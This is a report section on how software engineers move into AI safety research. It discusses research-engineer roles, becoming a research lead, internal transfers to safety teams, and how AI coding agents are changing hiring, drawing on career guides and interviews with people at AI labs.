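Engineers at safety organisations often do part of the research already, which gives them a big advantage over operations staff who want to become researchers. Much of technical AI safety is now empirical, meaning that people test ideas by running experiments on real AI models. Suppose a team wants a monitor that detects users planning a cyberattack. An engineer collects examples, trains the monitor, tests it on harmless requests and finds that it flags far too many of them. The engineer must then work out whether the cause is a bug, poor data or a bad idea, and what to try next. Making these decisions exercises the engineer's research taste, and the researchers on the project can see how well the engineer makes them.

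The job can therefore lead to published papers and to references based on research work, which operations staff struggle to get. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that its engineers do lots of research and that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. Its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* uses a single description for both titles, in which the person will build and run machine learning experiments.

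Engineers can also start with less context than people in soft operations. *AGI safety career advice*, an older guide for newcomers, recommends learning many of the field's ideas on the job, especially in engineering-heavy roles. It also treats coding skill as a much more important prerequisite than advanced math.

This advantage is smaller in theoretical research, which is mostly mathematics and conceptual argument. According to 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, there are fewer jobs in theoretical work, especially for people who carry out someone else's project.

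"Moving from engineering to research" can mean three moves, each with its own obstacles. A software engineer can become a research engineer, a research engineer can become a research lead, and an engineer who works on a company's products or infrastructure can transfer to its safety team.

### From software engineer to research engineer

In 2019, a researcher at FHI who coached career changers for 80,000 Hours thought this was often a realistic goal. In his view, an engineer with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance of getting a job at a top industry lab, and someone from a less prestigious company had a fair chance at a top academic lab.

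Two years later Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published an appeal for more engineers. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had made it possible to test many safety ideas by experiment, but the experiments needed software with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety knew how to manage projects of that size. Jones suggested that would-be applicants ask whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one (quoted in Rogers-Smith, 2022, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*). Experience of machine learning mattered less, because Anthropic could teach it.

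Anthropic still hires on this basis. It reports that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction. Jones had made the same point about interviews after seeing engineers apply for research jobs and do worse because interviewers judged them on their weaker skills.

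The "about half" figure shows that a lack of machine learning experience doesn't rule someone out, but an average software engineer can't infer much about their own chances from it. Anthropic's technical staff presumably include many people who work on products and infrastructure rather than safety. About half of the technical staff also have doctorates, and they may overlap with the half who had no machine learning experience, since a physicist with a doctorate could easily have none. Anthropic also doesn't say how many engineers without this experience it turned down.

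80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for empirical research jobs right away, even without a machine learning background. It repeats Jones's test and adds one from Google DeepMind, which was "probably interested" in interviewing people who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Both tests are several years old. Someone with a good AI coding agent could now finish either task much faster, so employers can presumably infer less from a pass than they used to.

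*How to be an AI safety research engineer*, written by a practitioner in Christchurch, New Zealand, tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting and to make sure they can afford it. The writer entered the field by teaching BlueDot's course at their own university, and BlueDot then hired them. The writer suggests that people early in their careers consider "a non-ideal role at an ideal org" and then move internally. This is the strategy this report examines, but the writer gives no example of anyone who followed it into research.

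### From research engineer to research lead

The vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, according to 80,000 Hours, though people who start by carrying out others' projects can become leads too. A doctorate takes four to six years, and its main benefit is probably practice at setting and pursuing a research agenda. Rogers-Smith warns that a research engineer has less time for research than a doctoral student. After three years of running other people's experiments, even a good engineer may have had few chances to choose which experiments to run.

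In April 2022, Rogers-Smith could name ten research leads who had no doctorate and whose work clearly deserved funding. That was a respectable number in a field that 80,000 Hours estimated had around 300 technical people that year, but he doesn't say how many of the ten had been engineers.

Job titles are becoming less of a barrier. In 2022 Google DeepMind required a doctorate for research scientists but not for research engineers, who could still lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators that it was worthwhile. In 2025 its safety team still advertised the two roles separately. By mid-2026 the company described a single role on that team, "member of technical staff", and said that some people's work would lean towards engineering and others' towards science. An engineer there may no longer need a new title to lead a project, but still has to persuade colleagues that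 the idea is good.

Neel Nanda became a research lead without a doctorate. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he finished his undergraduate degree with an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but took a year out and did three internships at AI safety labs, none of which he much enjoyed. He then became roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally to explain what they do. He later joined Google DeepMind, expecting to work as an individual researcher. His team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda gradually took over. At 26 he was running the team and had mentored about 50 people.

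Nanda attributes most of this to luck and timing, because a newcomer to a tiny, fast-growing field can soon become one of its most experienced people. Interpretability now has hundreds of researchers, so someone joining today won't gain seniority as quickly. He also worked in research from the start. His career shows that a research lead doesn't need a doctorate, but it is weak evidence that engineers can move into research.

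### From another team to the safety team

In the late 2010s an engineer at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, suggested that anyone who could get a job at Brain or DeepMind could probably find a suitable mentor and start safety work. The engineer knew of several fairly junior people who were doing so without being on a safety team. But these people were already researchers, as was also the case in the best-documented transfer since then.

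Alex Irpan moved to Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024 after eight years in robotics. He had done some research as a computer science undergraduate at Berkeley but was unsure whether he wanted to continue. He decided against a doctorate and joined Google's AI residency, a training programme, to try research for one more year. By 2023 he was a research scientist working on how robots learn.

His reasons for moving were partly personal. He had become one of the most senior people on the robotics team, which he found a little unsettling. He had thought about leaving three years earlier, but then his team won a puzzle competition and had to write the next one, which took up all of 2022. He also cared more about how agents choose actions than about robots, and expected AI agents that work only in software to arrive first. He estimated the chance of AI "wrecking everything" at about 2%, which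 he considered high enough to work on. Earlier safety research had seemed too theoretical to him, but there was now plenty of experimental work that suited his skills. He planned to choose projects that used his robotics experience while he caught up, and he wrote that the move might not be permanent.

Irpan changed research fields inside one company. His years in another field turned out to be useful preparation, which is encouraging for machine learning researchers who want to work on safety. A product engineer would have to learn the field and also prove that they could do research. Irpan doesn't say whether he had to compete for the position, so his account gives little idea of how hard the transfer would be for someone with a weaker record.

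Product engineers may find it easier to move into implementing safety measures than into safety research. In interviews in late 2025, MATS Research found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from production implementation, which means building safety measures into the models that customers use. Implementation requires senior software engineering skills, which people typically develop over years in industry. Companies fill these jobs largely with their existing engineers, who already know the systems. An engineer who transfers internally may therefore end up implementing other people's research.

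Implementing safety measures is hard and can be very useful. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the company's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed, languages and following instructions. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at any of the others. Nanda added that busy colleagues are much more likely to accept a safety measure if someone has already written the code. An engineer who knows the codebase can therefore sometimes get a measure adopted when a researcher with only a paper can't.

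Shah said his team had increasingly needed people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", rather than find the ideal method and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research. The team was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, but in 2026 it was advertising some jobs that depended more on engineering skill than on research experience. It also expected to spend a growing share of its effort on implementation. So outsiders can get at least some of this work, despite the companies' preference for their own engineers.

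This is good news for an engineer who mainly wants AI to be safe, but less so for someone who wants to choose research questions. They could join a respected safety team and still spend most of their time fitting known methods into a product. The two kinds of work do overlap, since Shah still wants implementers to have research taste so that they can design tests that show whether a safety measure works.

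### Engineers who never switch

Rogers-Smith worried about people who spend a couple of years building skills and then never move to the most valuable alignment work they could do. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) He thought people could easily convince themselves that their work was helping when it wasn't, even at a company that claimed to focus on safety. Operations staff are unlikely to mistake their work for research, but an engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could sincerely describe the work as either safety or product improvement.

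He nevertheless called Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, "a safe bet". A commenter on Rogers-Smith's guide shared the worry but was surprised by every name on the list except Redwood. The commenter asked whether he meant only the companies' safety teams, and thought it would be very bad to tell newcomers to trust the three leading developers of more powerful AI. This matters for anyone planning an internal transfer, because someone who joins such a company outside its safety team may never get to move, and in the meantime may be helping to build the systems that worry them.

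Rogers-Smith also saw a reason to take the risk, since most good mentors work outside alignment and he expected excellent engineers to find it fairly easy to specialise later. To avoid getting stuck, he recommended that people keep developing their own views on alignment, discuss career decisions with people who know the field and seriously intend to reconsider where they can do the best work. Because an intention is easy to put off, setting a date for this with a friend outside the company would probably work better.

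*Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a much harder line. It tells engineers never to join a company that is trying to build superhuman AI, even to work on safety, because most safety research there either helps the company build more powerful models or gives it an excuse to continue. It also rejects the argument that such a job is good training, saying that the companies offer little direct mentorship and that anyone they would hire for machine learning research could probably already do good research elsewhere.

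Nanda disagrees about what counts as useful safety work. He expects good safety research to make models more useful as well, since its aim is to make them do what people want. He judges a project by whether it helps safety more than it helps general progress in AI. This test is reasonable, but people inside a company will often be applying it to their own projects.

The argument about training is stronger for researchers than for software engineers, because someone Anthropic would hire for machine learning research probably has other options, while a good software engineer with no machine learning experience may not. Anthropic says it has hired many people without that experience. Still, an engineer who can get a job at a specialist safety organisation such as Redwood or Apollo Research avoids most of the problem, because these organisations have much less product work to get stuck in.

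### When AI writes the code

Jones appealed for engineers when few people in AI safety could build the software that experiments needed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so coding skill is less scarce. Some teams told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of the AI tools than junior ones. They noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted the output and built tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite.

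Employers still wanted what MATS Research calls Iterators, researchers who run experiments quickly within an established line of work. Research engineers fit this description well. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Teichman, who did the interviews, said that companies expect AI to replace much of what Iterators do within a few years, and now want Iterators with exceptional research taste. The interviews were about a year ago, and coding agents have improved a lot since.

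Automating experiments with AI weakens this route for junior engineers in particular. Research engineers have traditionally learned judgement by running experiments for someone more experienced. If AI runs most of those experiments, organisations have less reason to employ beginners, who then have fewer places to learn. But an engineer with good tools can try many more ideas in a month and find out which ones were bad. Someone who treats an AI agent as a fast but unreliable assistant might develop research taste sooner than engineers did in 2021, provided they choose some of the experiments themselves.

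Coding agents have already changed hiring. Google DeepMind's safety team says it mostly cares how productive applicants will be with strong coding agents. It allows agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most applicants who choose not to use them to fail. The engineer in Christchurch says some research fellowships still require applicants to pass coding interviews without AI. Newcomers may therefore have to prepare for both kinds of interview.

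There is little direct evidence on how many junior engineers safety teams now hire. Anthropic doesn't currently offer internships. Google DeepMind doesn't require all its recruits to be experienced researchers, but it wants self-starters who can make good choices under uncertainty, which junior applicants will find hard to show without projects of their own. Engineering still looks like a good route into research for a software engineer with several years' experience who can judge and correct what an AI system produces. A recent graduate considering a junior engineering job should ask who chooses the experiments, and whether engineers on the team have led any.
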